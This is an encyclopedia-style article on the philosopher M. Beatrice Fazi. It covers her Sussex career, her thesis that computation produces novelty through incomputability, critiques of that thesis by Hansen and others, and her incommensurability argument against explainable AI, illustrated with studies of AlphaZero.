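# M. Beatrice Fazi, philosopher of computation at the University of Sussex

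## Education, posts at Sussex and main publications

M. Beatrice Fazi is a philosopher of computation and Associate Professor in Digital Humanities at the University of Sussex. She studied philosophy in Italy and cultural studies in London, and also writes about technology and media. Her monograph *Contingent Computation* came out in 2018. Since then she has written a good deal about artificial intelligence, and lately about systems that generate text.

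Philosophers of computation study what computing is rather than how to build better computers. They ask whether a program is a piece of mathematics, an event in a machine, or both; whether a procedure whose every step follows a rule can produce anything new; and whether a machine that writes a passable paragraph has done any thinking and, if so, whether that thinking resembles ours. Many philosophers come to these questions from logic or cognitive science. Fazi knows the logic, but she also draws on Immanuel Kant, the mathematician turned metaphysician Alfred North Whitehead, and the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze. Her readers are as likely to work in media studies as in philosophy departments.

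Some terms recur throughout Fazi's work. Computation is the step-by-step processing of symbols or numbers by fixed rules, whatever machine carries it out. Ontology is the study of what exists, and epistemology is the study of what people can know and how. A neural network is a program made of layers of connected numerical units, and training on examples sets the strengths of the connections. A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and then generates it. A representation is something that stands for something else. In a neural network, it is a pattern of numbers that encodes features of the data. Abstraction, the term Fazi relies on most, means forming a general notion or model by leaving out particulars.

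### Education

Fazi took her first degree, a Laurea in Philosophy, at the University of Macerata in Italy. She then took an MA and a PhD at the Centre for Cultural Studies at Goldsmiths, University of London, according to her entry in Monoskop, an online encyclopaedia of the arts and humanities. She also taught at Goldsmiths, Anglia Ruskin University and London South Bank University.

Fazi's doctoral thesis, *The Aesthetics of Contingent Computation*, is dated 31 July 2015. In it, Fazi (2015) treated computation as a method of abstraction that orders reality by logical and quantitative means. She argued that computation has a dynamism of its own, and disputed the picture of programs as static formulas that capture a moving world. She looked for evidence in the most formal results in the field, Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Alan Turing's work on problems that no algorithm can solve.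 This was unusual, since humanities scholars who want to find openness in digital technology tend to turn to its users, its glitches or its social setting.

Goldsmiths has closed the full text of the thesis to the public until 31 July 2029, so readers who want the developed argument need the 2018 book, which has almost the same subtitle.

### Posts at Sussex

Fazi's first post at Sussex was Research Fellow in Digital Humanities and Computational Culture at the Sussex Humanities Lab. She was also on the faculty of what was then the School of Media, Film and Music. She still held the fellowship around the time her book appeared, since the Berlin media-art festival transmediale used that title for her in *Beatrice Fazi*, a speaker's biography for its 2018 edition.

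The Lab is a research centre where people from the humanities, the arts and computer science work together on digital technology. In the University of Sussex's *David M. Berry*, one of its founders describes it as a £3 million centre and credits it with training a generation of doctoral researchers in digital methods and critical computing. Its projects have included a catalogue of interviews with former BBC staff, research on whether machines can monitor biodiversity from the sounds of a forest, and a network on public anxiety about automation. Much of this work involves making or using tools, whereas Fazi contributed philosophy on the automation of thought and on what computers can and cannot compute. The Lab is now called SHL Digital, and Fazi is one of its fellows.

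She also led a project there, "Digital Culture and the Limits of Computation", on a Small Research Grant from the British Academy and the Leverhulme Trust. The University of Sussex's *Directory of Projects (past)* describes two groups of scholars who discuss the limits of computation but rarely talk to each other. For mathematicians and computer scientists, the limit is Turing's 1936 result that some well-defined problems have no algorithmic solution. Humanities scholars draw on phenomenology, critical theory and poststructuralism to make the looser claim that life, experience and culture will always exceed what anyone can calculate. Fazi proposed bringing the mathematical notion of incomputability into the cultural theory of digital media, because both groups are trying to understand mechanisation. But the two limits are different enough that a person could accept either and reject the other.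 Turing's is internal to computation and holds for any machine that follows rules, while the humanities scholars are concerned with what calculation fails to reach.

After the fellowship Fazi became Lecturer in Digital Humanities and then Reader, a British rank traditionally just below professor. Duke FHI's *Synthesis in Generative AI*, which announces a talk she gave to a working group at Duke University, places her readership in the School of Media, Arts and Humanities. The school's name helps to date the readership, because Sussex created the school in 2020 by merging several older ones, including Media, Film and Music, and turned it into the Faculty of Media, Arts and Humanities in September 2024, as University of Sussex's *Professor Cornel Sandvoss appointed as Executive Dean* (2024) records. The faculty was still recruiting under that name in August 2026, in University of Sussex's *Assistant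 Professor in Digital Media* (2026).

Her change from Reader to Associate Professor is almost certainly a retitling. Sussex used to have both senior lecturers and readers at its grade 9. From 1 January 2025 it replaced both titles with Associate Professor, though existing staff could keep their old title (University of Sussex, *Academic job titles update*, 2024). Fazi is listed as Associate Professor in Digital Humanities in University of Sussex's *Academic faculty*, and she uses the title herself. SHL Digital's *People* still listed her as Reader in September 2026. The episode notes to Bazdyrieva's *Digital Butterflies w/ M. Beatrice Fazi*, a podcast from December 2025, give her title as "Professor". At Sussex that title belongs to the grade above, and the podcast most likely used it loosely.

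In autumn 2025 Fazi spent part of a research leave in Vienna as a Fellow of the Weibel Institute for Digital Cultures at the University of Applied Arts. She wrote on Bluesky on 9 October that she would start the following week, and on 13 November that she was nearly halfway through (Fazi, 2025). The main public event was a conversation with the philosopher Anna Longo on 4 December. They discussed how computational systems construct meaning and whether large language models amount to new semiotic agents (makers and users of signs), according to *Languages of AI* (Weibel Institute for Digital Cultures, 2026). The evening ended with a sound performance by Dario Sanfilippo. Two weeks later Fazi discussed abstraction as an activity that produces worlds on a podcast with Asia Bazdyrieva, a media theorist at the institute.

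That year she also spoke in Paris in June, at Lancaster University in July, and in the autumn at an event of the Royal Institute of Philosophy and the Sussex philosophy department. In November she invited applications from doctoral students who wanted to work with her on computation, AI and the philosophy of technology. She served on the programme committee of the eighth conference on the History and Philosophy of Computing, held in Aachen in December.

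### Publications

Fazi's main publications since the thesis, in order:

- Fazi's *Contingent computation* (2018), the monograph, in which she locates indeterminacy inside computation itself.
- Fazi's *Digital aesthetics* (2019), an article in the journal *Theory, Culture & Society* on the mismatch between continuous sensation and discrete digital technology.
- "Can a Machine Think (Anything New)?" (2019), an article against judging AI by how well it imitates human thinking.
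- "Beyond Human" (2021), an article on why people may be unable to translate what a neural network does into terms they understand.
- "The Computational Search for Unity" (2024), an article on how generative AI combines many representations into a whole.
- A reply to the media theorist Shane Denson (July 2025), in which she defends and extends the 2024 argument.
- *Digital Theory* (2025), a short book with three co-authors.

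Fazi also edited "Algorithmic Thought", a section in the December 2021 double issue of *Theory, Culture & Society*. The title is her term for machine operations of abstraction, considered as a kind of thinking distinct from the human kind. The same issue contains a twenty-page interview with her, *Explorations in the Indeterminacy of Computation* (Beer, 2021), which covers contingency, abstraction and experience and is probably an easier introduction to her work than the monograph.

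*Digital Theory* is the broadest statement of her position. She wrote it with Alexander R. Galloway, a programmer and media theorist, and two scholars of German, Matthew Handelman and Leif Weatherby. Meson press published the book with the University of Minnesota Press, and it is free to download.

*Digital Theory* (Fazi, Galloway and colleagues, 2025) begins by defining the digital as a form of mediation that uses discrete units. This definition doesn't refer to machines, whereas most people use "digital" to mean phones, servers and the companies that sell them. A discrete unit is separate from its neighbours with nothing in between, as the letter A is from the letter B. The analog is mediation by continuous variation, the way a column of mercury rises and falls with the temperature.

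This definition makes the history of the digital much longer than the history of electronics. It includes double-entry bookkeeping, which the German media theorist Bernard Siegert had already placed in the same lineage as the modern circuit, and goes back as far as Euclid and the Pythagoreans. Even the modern argument over the words "digital" and "analog" is older than the personal computer. John von Neumann and Norbert Wiener were debating them in March 1950 at one of the Macy Conferences, the meetings where cybernetics took shape. The drawback of such a thin definition is that it covers a great deal, including alphabets, coins and beads on a string, and all three of the book's chapters complicate it.

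Much of the introduction attacks a belief common in the humanities, that the analog is richer or truer than the digital. On this view, the world is fundamentally continuous, so anyone who studies discrete units is studying an illusion. Fazi and her co-authors call this "analog chauvinism" and argue that the analog, if it exists at all, is only the digital's equal. They make the same complaint about critics of AI hype who keep appealing to the body. They think these critics don't take the formal and rational side of the digital seriously enough to counter the dangers it poses in its capitalist form. That seems fair against anyone whose whole case rests on embodiment, but one can also doubt a chatbot because it gets things wrong, which requires no view about whether the world is continuous.

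Although Fazi has drawn on Deleuze since her doctorate, she and her colleagues count him among the great philosophers of the analog and wonder whether his philosophy fits the digital at all. She already had reservations as a doctoral student. For Deleuze, indeterminacy belongs to sensation and to thought bound up with feeling, and she tried to show in her thesis that it belongs to formal logic as well.

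Fazi's own chapter, "What Is Digital Theory?", makes the strongest claim in the volume, that the digital is itself a form of thought. Galloway sees the digital as one of the techniques that rational thought has developed over its history, while Handelman and Weatherby see it as a version of dialectical reason, which proceeds by working through oppositions. Fazi argues that nobody has access to reality without abstraction, which both separates and unifies. To think of red, a person has to detach the colour from this apple and also group apples, bricks and fire engines under one heading. Theory also separates and unifies, as does digital mediation, which cuts its material into units and combines them into wholes. Since all three have the same structure, the digital counts as thinking even without a computer. In her view, media scholars have overlooked this because they usually define the digital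 through a proxy instead of asking what it is in itself.

As outlined here, the argument doesn't show that two things with the same structure are the same thing. A post office sorting machine separates letters and then gathers them by destination, and few people would call that thinking. Fazi might accept that the machine thinks, or she might reply that its categories come from whoever designed it, but the second reply would mean that structure alone isn't enough for thinking.

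The analog is also a problem for Fazi's argument. A thermometer abstracts too, since it registers only a room's temperature, and it shows the result by continuous variation. If analog mediation abstracts and is the digital's equal, then the premise that all access to reality involves abstraction gives no special reason to think that thought takes the form of discrete units. Fazi says that the digital needs no opposite to be recognised for what it is. That may be right as a point about definition, but it leaves open whether thought itself comes in discrete units. Her co-authors do not all agree with her on this, and the four of them admit in the introduction that they have no full consensus on the analog or the digital.

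## Computational aesthetics and the claim that computation can create something new

Fazi's defence of the digital goes back to her doctoral thesis and *Contingent Computation*, where she claims that a computer can create something new while doing exactly what its program prescribes. She means ontological novelty, in which the computation adds something to reality whether or not it surprises anybody.

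She pursues this claim under the name of computational aesthetics, by which she means the study of what computational processes are and can become. The term has little to do with beauty, and it isn't limited to art made with computers, so a payroll program is as good a subject as an interactive installation. Nor does she offer a theory of sensation, despite the Greek root *aisthesis*, and she leaves the question of how a screen or a soundtrack affects a body to other scholars. She wants to know where computation gets its potential to generate anything. A metaphysician could ask this without calling it aesthetics, but Fazi uses the word because she understands aesthetics as the study of how reality produces the new.

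### Discrete machines and continuous sensation

Fazi started from the problem that digital computing is discrete, which a digital recording of a violin illustrates. The string moves smoothly, but the recorder measures the sound thousands of times a second and stores each measurement as a whole number. Faster sampling narrows the gaps, but the machine still works with separate values. In a 2016 chapter on computational aesthetics, Fazi and Matthew Fuller, a scholar of software culture, had already discussed discreteness as one of the features of computing.

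In her 2019 article on digital aesthetics, Fazi argues that this mismatch has left the field stuck. Many media theorists take from Deleuze the idea that new things come from the "virtual", a potential that is real but has not yet taken definite form. Deleuze distinguished it from mere possibility, which is more like a set of predefined options. A chess program seems to have only possibilities, since the rules already specify every legal move. The theorist Brian Massumi therefore attributed all novelty to the analog and called the digital "machinic habit". Others tried to defend the computer's capacity for novelty by ascribing virtuality to it, usually by coupling it with a body that feels.

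Fazi thinks that attaching a discrete machine to a sensing body fails to show that computation can create something new, because it combines two incompatible accounts of how reality is structured. If novelty requires continuous sensation, then it comes from the body rather than the machine. She looks instead for indeterminacy in the discrete steps of computation.

### Formal systems and the halting problem

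A formal system has symbols, rules for combining them into formulas, some starting formulas (the axioms) and rules for deriving further formulas from those. A proof is a finite chain of such derivations, and anyone can check it without knowing what the symbols mean. A computer program similarly starts from definitions and proceeds by rules. People who deny that computers create anything usually cite this resemblance, arguing that whatever comes out was already implicit in what went in.

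The philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz found the same feature attractive. Fazi (2018), in *Can a machine think (anything new)?*, summarises his plan: compile all human knowledge, choose symbols to express it, and reduce deduction to rules for those symbols, so that people could settle disputes by calculating. Fazi uses the term "metacomputational" for the approach that holds that calculation can account for everything real. She thinks its critics and its enthusiasts both wrongly see formal systems as closed.

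She challenges that picture with the same two results she used in her thesis. Gödel's incompleteness theorem, in its modern form, applies to any consistent formal system that can express basic arithmetic and whose axioms a machine could list. Every such system leaves some arithmetical statements neither provable nor refutable. The mathematician David Hilbert had asked for a mechanical method of deciding whether any given statement is provable, and Turing then proved that no such method exists. To do so, he had to define a mechanical method, which he took to be a finite set of instructions that a machine carries out one step at a time.

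The best-known example of an incomputable problem is the halting problem, which later logicians drew out of Turing's work. Some programs finish and some run forever. Could one program tell which, for every program and every input? The proof that none can is short:

1. Suppose such a program exists, and call it H. Given the text of any program and an input, H always prints the correct verdict, "stops" or "runs forever", after a finite time.
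2. Use H to build another program, D. Given the text of a program P, D has H determine what P would do with its own text as input. If H prints "stops", D enters an endless loop. If H prints "runs forever", D stops.
3. Run D on its own text. If D stops, then H printed "runs forever" about this very run and was wrong. If D runs forever, then H printed "stops" and was wrong again.
4. Either way H makes a mistake, which contradicts the first step. So H cannot exist.

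Fazi takes this as a discovery about what computation is, whereas most readers take it as a limit on what computers can do. *Technics and Contingency* (Díaz Alva, 2023), a close reading of her book by a doctoral student at Leuphana University Lüneburg, quotes her conclusion that "computation is made up of quantities, yet these quantities cannot be fully counted". One can always add axioms to a formal system and steps to a calculation. She infers that formal procedures contain an infinity that no finite procedure uses up, and this is the indeterminacy she was looking for.

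Fazi prefers Turing to Gödel. Gödel believed that mathematicians could grasp by intuition some truths that their formal systems cannot prove, which makes the open-endedness of mathematics depend on a human mind. Turing's result concerns only rule-following machinery.

For Fazi, computation is contingent even when it runs correctly. A glitch is a departure from the rule, so anyone who relies on glitches for contingency concedes that the rule itself can produce nothing new. She similarly criticizes programs that imitate evolution or other natural processes, because their designers assume that indeterminacy belongs only to the physical and biological world and that computing has to borrow it. She argues that a preset rule is already contingent, "thanks to the infinity that is inscribed in its being preprogrammed".

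### From Deleuze to Whitehead

Fazi needs a metaphysics to get from an infinity in mathematics to novelty in the world. She keeps Deleuze's ideas that indeterminacy is productive and that aesthetics is about this production. As in her thesis, she differs from him by also looking for this productive indeterminacy in the intelligible, the side of reality that people reach only by abstraction.

Whitehead suits her better. He thought that the world consists of brief events, which he called actual occasions, and that lasting things such as stones and people are groups of these events. An occasion takes in data from earlier events, along with what he called eternal objects, which are pure possibilities such as a shade of red or a geometrical shape. It combines all this into one definite outcome and then perishes, leaving the outcome as data for later occasions. Whitehead called this process experience.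 Fazi stresses that experience in this sense is just a thing's determination of itself, so she isn't claiming that computer programs have feelings.

In Whitehead's metaphysics, reality consists of discrete events that build up continuity, so a machine that works in steps no longer seems to distort a continuous world. These events, which he calls actual occasions, also have a conceptual side as well as a physical one, which gives Fazi a place for formal indeterminacy. Her thesis describes "computational actual occasions", discrete processes that end by producing a structure. In her book, the incomputable takes the role of Whitehead's eternal objects.

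Fazi had tried out the comparison earlier, in a chapter with the theorist Luciana Parisi. In *Do Algorithms Have Fun?*, Parisi and Fazi (2014) take up Whitehead's remark that an occasion reaches "satisfaction" when it is complete. An algorithm that finishes its task is complete in the same way, so they playfully suggest that it enjoys itself. This places the algorithm's independence in carrying out the procedure rather than in escaping from it.

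The whole argument, put as premises, comes to this:

Premise 1: A computation is an actual occasion, a process that makes something indeterminate determinate.

Fazi argues that computation can create something new partly because Gödel and Turing found an indeterminacy inside formal computation. On her account, this indeterminacy does not have to come from users, accidents or the environment.

Premise 3: A process that determines an indeterminacy produces something new.

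Conclusion: Computation produces novelty, and does so by following its rules.

### Does the limit reach any actual program?

Most computer scientists would object to Premise 2. Turing showed that no single method can answer every question in a certain infinite collection, but the collection's being infinite does not make any individual program open-ended. Given its input, an ordinary program follows its instructions exactly at each step, and it either stops or does not. For example, a program that adds two and two and prints the answer stops every time, and anyone can prove that it will.

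Endlessness also differs from incomputability. A program that prints the digits of pi will never finish, and one can always add another step to it. Yet pi is computable, and the program determines every digit. So Turing's discovery cannot be that more steps are always available, although Fazi's interpretation of his result relies heavily on that fact.

Parisi and Fazi tried to close the gap using the work of the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. He defined Omega, the probability that a randomly chosen program will halt, and proved that no program can keep generating its digits correctly forever. Díaz Alva reports that they concluded from this that randomness operates inside algorithmic procedures, not beyond them. But Omega depends on the behaviour of all programs together, so it doesn't make the inference to a single program any safer. Chaitin's theory also supports an argument for the other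 side, because it measures the information in a string of symbols by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A program running without outside input therefore cannot output more information than it contains, so by that measure computation creates nothing new.

Fazi comes closest to answering the objection in her reply to Díaz Alva. In *Machines That Create*, Fazi (2024) writes that the contingency she means is not randomness, unpredictability, unknowability, chaos or chance, nor the result of an error. So she can agree that the adding program is perfectly predictable. She says it is novel because the process "brings itself into being".

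This resolves one difficulty but creates another. A program's thousandth run is a new event, but so is the thousandth drip from a tap, and we can establish that without the halting problem. If every occasion is new simply by occurring, the argument doesn't need premise 2, which matters only if the incomputable makes a difference to the individual run. Fazi does hold that computational operations "confront indeterminacy in each and every iterative process", because dividing the infinite into finite steps is part of what computing is. But that reason concerns the definition of computing, and it doesn't explain what remained undetermined in a sum that ended after a few steps.

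She could reply that incomputability identifies the kind of potential that belongs to computers and not to taps. This thesis about what is distinctive in computation would be more modest and probably easier to defend, but her account of how novelty is produced would still depend on Whitehead.

Mark B. N. Hansen, a media theorist at Duke University who also builds on Whitehead, doubts that Whitehead's philosophy supports Fazi's argument. He objects that every actual occasion has both a physical and a conceptual pole, and in *The Contingency of Process, or Why There Is No Computation-in-itself* (2024) he argues that contingency therefore cannot be purely formal. If a computation were contingent because of its axioms, it would be contingent before anyone ran it. Hansen holds that contingency comes about only when a concrete event, involving input data, hardware and electricity, settles something.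 He thinks Fazi has mistaken an abstraction from computing for computing itself.

Fazi includes the hardware in her account, saying that computational occasions take in physical data as well as addressing their own logical indeterminacy. Hansen objects that she lets the logical side supply contingency by itself, and the objection seems right as a reading of Whitehead. Fazi is free to depart from Whitehead, but her first premise comes from him. Hansen also cites the computer scientist A. A. Cavia, who would locate the indeterminacy in the time a procedure takes to reach a decision rather than in the incomplete axioms. This at least connects the indeterminacy to actual runs of a program, though a deterministic program remains deterministic however long it takes.

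### Díaz Alva's analysis and generative AI

Díaz Alva is more sympathetic. He separates three meanings of contingency in computing: unstable operation, unpredictability, and the production of something new. He contrasts an "externality thesis", that computers get their contingency from the life around them, with an "internality thesis", that they have their own. Fazi clearly holds the second, and Díaz Alva argues that Hansen does too. Fazi had read Hansen differently. In a 2016 review of his book *Feed-Forward*, she described it as mainly a study of human experience with media and complained that it neglected calculation. In Díaz Alva's view, sensors and data processing add to what the world has available for later events, whether or not a person notices.

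Díaz Alva therefore proposes that the two accounts fit together. Hansen explains the potential that past events leave behind, which Whitehead called real potentiality, and Fazi explains the pure potentiality that belongs to no particular event. However, Hansen accepts this proposal only if pure potentiality is part of real potentiality, which removes the independence Fazi wanted for it. Díaz Alva doesn't pursue how the incomputable gets into a single run. His interest is partly political, because he expects that people who picture computers as wholly deterministic will also assume that the technology is meant to eliminate contingency.

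Fazi accepts his distinction and in her reply explains how her book relates to generative AI, the systems that produce text, images and code on request. Readers had told her that the book looked prescient, but she is wary of the compliment. The "generative" in generative AI refers to a type of statistical model, whereas she had argued that all computation is generative. In debates about these systems, people also use "aesthetics" in the traditional sense, asking whether a synthetic picture is beautiful or who counts as its author.

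Fazi places machine learning closer to the externality thesis. These systems learn from examples, as people do, and model change as what past data make probable. Image generators that work by removing noise get their variation from a similar source. Generative AI is therefore an awkward illustration of her thesis. A trained network is still a program, so on her account it has internal potential. But a pocket calculator does too, and she gives no reason to think the network has more.

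Fazi calls creativity a "tired and tiresome" concept, worn out by the economic demand for permanent innovation. She thinks it is legitimate to ask whether machines create as people do, but she would first ask what creation is. People who praise a program's output as creative usually mean that it looks like human work, and she has long objected to judging machines by that standard. In *Can a machine think (anything new)?*, she had looked for novelty in the way a machine reasons. The chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, evaluated 200 million positions a second, and no human player thinks like that. This kind of novelty is easier to defend than the ontological kind, and it does not depend on incomputability.

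In 2026 AI systems proved theorems that had been open for decades, which counts against the view that a computer can only return what people already know. The proofs don't settle the ontological question of whether computation can create something new, because a critic can answer that the theorems already followed from the axioms, and because Fazi claims novelty even for a program that adds two and two.

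## Explainable AI and the gap between human and machine abstraction

In "Can a Machine Think (Anything New)?", where she looks for novelty in Deep Blue's reasoning, Fazi also argues against judging machines by how well they imitate people. She traces this habit to 1950, when Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test. In his "imitation game", a judge puts written questions to a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Fazi thinks the test encouraged what she calls the "simulative paradigm", the assumption that a machine thinks only insofar as it does what a thinking human would do.

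Fazi acknowledges that AI researchers have priorities other than passing the Turing test, but she finds that people with no interest in the test also use human thought as the measure, including sceptics who say a computer merely simulates thought. She would rather accept that machines and living things differ, and then ask what the machine's own procedures amount to. Besides Deep Blue, she discusses high-frequency trading, in which programs scan several markets and execute orders in fractions of a second. No human trader works like that, and she calls purely computational reasoning "dramatically alien to us".

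Fazi thinks machine learning supports her case, because even the programmers can't follow what a trained network does and so can't compare its learning with a person's. This inference is weak, because someone who can't tell what a network is doing also can't tell that it differs from what people do. Neuroscientists can't fully follow a brain either. Fazi needs a separate reason to think that networks and people differ.

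### Why nobody can read a deep network

She offers one in *Beyond Human* (2021), which first appeared online in November 2020. Her opening example is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that plays the board game Go. DeepMind, Google's AI company, had trained an earlier program, AlphaGo, on millions of moves from past human games, and it beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. It started with random moves and improved by playing against itself, and its training took days, while AlphaGo's had taken months.

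DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". Fazi interprets this as freedom from human ways of abstracting. She therefore rejects the word "superhuman", which suggests human abilities to a greater degree, and prefers "non-human" or "inhuman".

Both programs use deep learning, meaning a neural network with several hidden layers between input and output. Each layer turns the numbers from the layer below into a new representation. Programmers don't choose the connection strengths, or weights, but anyone with access can print them all out. Fazi points out that the printout would hardly explain why a program chose a particular move, even to someone who could do the arithmetic.

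Fazi draws on the information scholar Jenna Burrell's distinction between three kinds of opacity. The first arises because companies and governments keep algorithms secret, and the second because most people can't read code. The third, which is the kind that matters to Fazi, comes from a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over huge numbers of variables and the scale at which people reason. A court could order disclosure and people could learn to program, but an expert with full access would still face this mismatch.

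She also borrows a contrast that the statistician Leo Breiman drew in 2001 between traditional statisticians and machine-learning researchers. Traditional statisticians treat nature as a black box, whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose workings are hidden, and they build models to describe those workings. A bank's statistician, for example, might write an equation in which income raises the chance of repayment and debt lowers it. Machine-learning researchers mainly want a model that predicts well, whether or not it resembles the workings.

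Fazi goes further than Breiman. She argues that abstraction in statistics simplifies until a person can understand what is left, whereas a deep network constructs a second black box beside the first. This is the algorithmic thought that her journal section discusses, and in her *Introduction* to it she connects the AI boom with the study of what thinking is. Breiman, however, was describing what modellers aim for. A model that nobody built for explanation may still be explicable, just as physiologists can explain the heart although nobody designed it to be explained.

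### A handwritten zero

Fazi's example is a program that recognises a handwritten zero. In a toy version of her example, a scanner divides each digit into nine squares and records how dark each square is, from 0 for white to 1 for black. The first two columns below show scans of a zero and a one, laid out as they would appear on paper. The other two columns each show a set of weights, with one weight per square.

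| A zero | A one | Weights a person might choose | Weights training might produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8  0.9  0.7 | 0.1  0.9  0.0 | 1  1  1 | 0.9  −0.4  1.1 |
| 0.9  0.1  0.8 | 0.0  0.9  0.1 | 1  −8  1 | 0.7  −1.3  0.2 |
| 0.6  0.9  0.9 | 0.1  0.8  0.0 | 1  1  1 | −0.2  0.5  0.8 |

To score a scan, the program multiplies each darkness value by its weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "zero". With the person's weights, the zero scores 6.5 − 0.8 = 5.7 and the one scores 2.0 − 7.2 = −5.2. A person would describe a zero as dark round the edge and light in the middle, and these weights express that description.

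In training, by contrast, the program starts with arbitrary weights, scores thousands of labelled scans, and after its mistakes shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It might end up with weights like those in the last column, which give the zero a score of 2.84 and the one a score of −1.04. Both answers are right, but it is hard to see why darkness at the top middle should count against a zero, when zeros are dark there.

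One guess is that ones are dark there too. The most negative weight is in the centre, which agrees with the human rule. With hundreds of squares and many layers, we soon run out of such guesses. Fazi concludes that the network forms representations that a human "would have not (and could have not) abstracted". The example supports "would have not" much better than "could have not".

### Incommensurability and the case against translation

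Fazi calls the relation between human and machine abstraction incommensurability. The term comes from Greek mathematics, where two lengths are incommensurable if no unit fits a whole number of times into both. The side and diagonal of a square are the standard example. Suppose a unit did fit, *b* times into the side and *a* times into the diagonal, and take the largest such unit, so that *a* and *b* have no common factor. By Pythagoras, *a*² = 2*b*². So *a* is even, say 2*c*, which gives *b*² = 2*c*² and makes *b* even as well. But then *a* and *b* have 2 as a common factor, which is a contradiction, so no such unit exists.

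In 1962 the philosophers of science Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend independently applied the word "incommensurable" to scientific theories. Before Copernicus, astronomers counted the Sun as a planet but not the Earth. Copernicans reversed this, so the two sides used the word "planet" for different sets of bodies. Feyerabend saw the problem as one of meaning, while Kuhn thought that rival scientists might also lack common methods, classifications and even perceptions. Other philosophers, including Donald Davidson, attacked the idea.

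Fazi wants what she calls a "radical version". Kuhn's astronomers disagreed about the sky, but they all had eyes and had all grown up speaking a human language. She thinks that people and computing machines have no comparable common ground. Her argument against much of explainable AI (XAI), the research that aims to make AI decisions understandable to people, runs roughly like this:

1. To explain a machine's decision is to represent the machine's abstractions to a person.
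2. Sharing an abstraction requires some experience common to whoever communicates it and whoever receives it.
3. People and computing machines have no such experience in common.
4. So a satisfactory translation of machine abstractions into human ones may be impossible, and researchers who treat explanation as translation may find nothing to translate.

In the last step of her argument, Fazi adapts a phrase from Langdon Winner, who warned in 1993 that sociologists who opened the black box of technology risked "finding it empty". In her version, the box has plenty in it, but perhaps nothing that a person could ever have represented.

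Fazi qualifies this a good deal. She thinks comparing human and machine thinking is necessary, but that any comparison will be partial because people can only make it in their own terms. She denies that this is relativism. She also says that machine abstractions are beyond human expression "at present", which leaves open whether they always will be.

Fazi's most important qualification comes from Kuhn, who distinguished translating a term from interpreting it. Modern chemistry has no equivalent for "phlogiston", the substance that burning things supposedly gave off, but a student can still learn what the word meant by learning how eighteenth-century chemists used it. So even if machine abstractions have no human equivalents, people might be able to learn them. Fazi ends by asking whether taking the machine's incommensurable operations seriously would be enough to produce a shared account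 of what makes a good explanation, which she leaves to future research.

### Does explanation need shared experience?

The second premise is doubtful because it applies only if the network itself does the communicating. In most XAI, a researcher studies the network and explains it to a doctor or a bank customer, who has plenty of experience in common with the researcher. There seems to be no reason why the network must share that experience too. An engineer can explain why a bridge collapsed without having anything in common with the bridge, and a zoologist can explain how a bat catches moths by echolocation without knowing what that is like for the bat.

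Fazi could answer that networks, unlike bridges, form abstractions, so an explanation that omits the abstractions omits the thinking. That is a reasonable answer for someone who wants to understand algorithmic thought. But a customer who wants to know why the bank refused a loan may need much less, for instance that the same application with a slightly higher income would have succeeded. The bank can establish this by rerunning the model with only the income changed.

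This also challenges the first premise. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) defends explanations that researchers construct by interpreting a model's behaviour, even without access to its internal mechanisms. Such explanations are approximate, but they can justify scientific understanding if researchers state their limits and test their reliability. The Greek precedent fits this position, because incommensurability in the original sense never prevented useful approximation. No fraction equals the ratio of a square's diagonal to its side, but 7/5 is close, 17/12 is closer, and one can continue to any accuracy.

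The idea Fazi borrows from the philosophy of science may also not fit explainable AI. The philosopher Andrés Páez argues that explainability, as XAI researchers use the word, "bears little resemblance" to the traditional concept of scientific explanation. If he is right, conclusions about whether one scientific theory can be explained in terms of another don't automatically apply to software that highlights part of an X-ray.

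Rabiza defends a mechanistic approach to explaining neural networks, in which researchers divide a network into neurons, circuits and patterns of activity, work out what each part does, and explain how the parts work together. Rabiza's case studies, from image recognition and language modelling, suggest that this approach can reveal features that simpler techniques miss. A mechanistic explanation is more like an engineer's account of an engine than a translation, so Fazi's argument doesn't obviously apply to it. The difficulty is practical, because a large network has an enormous number of parts.

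In *Rejecting Cognitivism*, Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023) use phenomenology, the philosophical description of lived experience, to make sense of deep learning, whereas Fazi sees no common ground between human experience and neural networks. They compare training to the way past experience settles into habit, as when a blind man stops noticing his cane and feels the pavement through it. They also discuss RotNet, a network that detects how far someone has rotated an image. It relies heavily on faces, and the phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty thought that people do the same when they get their bearings in a tilted scene. But these comparisons are between processes and don't show that RotNet experiences anything, so they don't refute Fazi's third premise if "experience" means conscious experience. It is then less clear, however, why explanation should depend on conscious experience.

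### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess is the best test so far of whether people can learn what a self-taught machine has abstracted. AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, learned the game without seeing any human play. Yet Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) that they could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the numbers inside the trained network. This suggests some common ground between human and machine abstraction, although the researchers found human concepts partly because they looked for them.

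Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not already have. When AlphaZero considers a position, it searches through possible continuations and prefers one. Each position along the way produces a list of numbers inside the network, *z*. The researchers compared the preferred continuation with worse ones and searched for a list of weights, *v*, such that at every step

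*v* · *z*(preferred) ≥ *v* · *z*(worse)

The dot is the same multiply-and-add operation as in the handwritten zero. Many lists can satisfy the condition, so they chose the one whose weights had the smallest total size, which leaves most weights at zero. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. Each resulting list was a candidate concept.

The researchers then used each candidate concept to teach an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, and kept the concept only if that version improved on new positions. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They dropped 27.1% of the rest because those concepts fitted human games at least as well as AlphaZero's own.

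Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final stage. They solved puzzles built from the concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. They received no name or description of any concept. One player went from 0 correct out of 12 to 5, another from 4 to 7, and a third from 3 to 5. The fourth improved only from 38% to 44%, according to the preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2.

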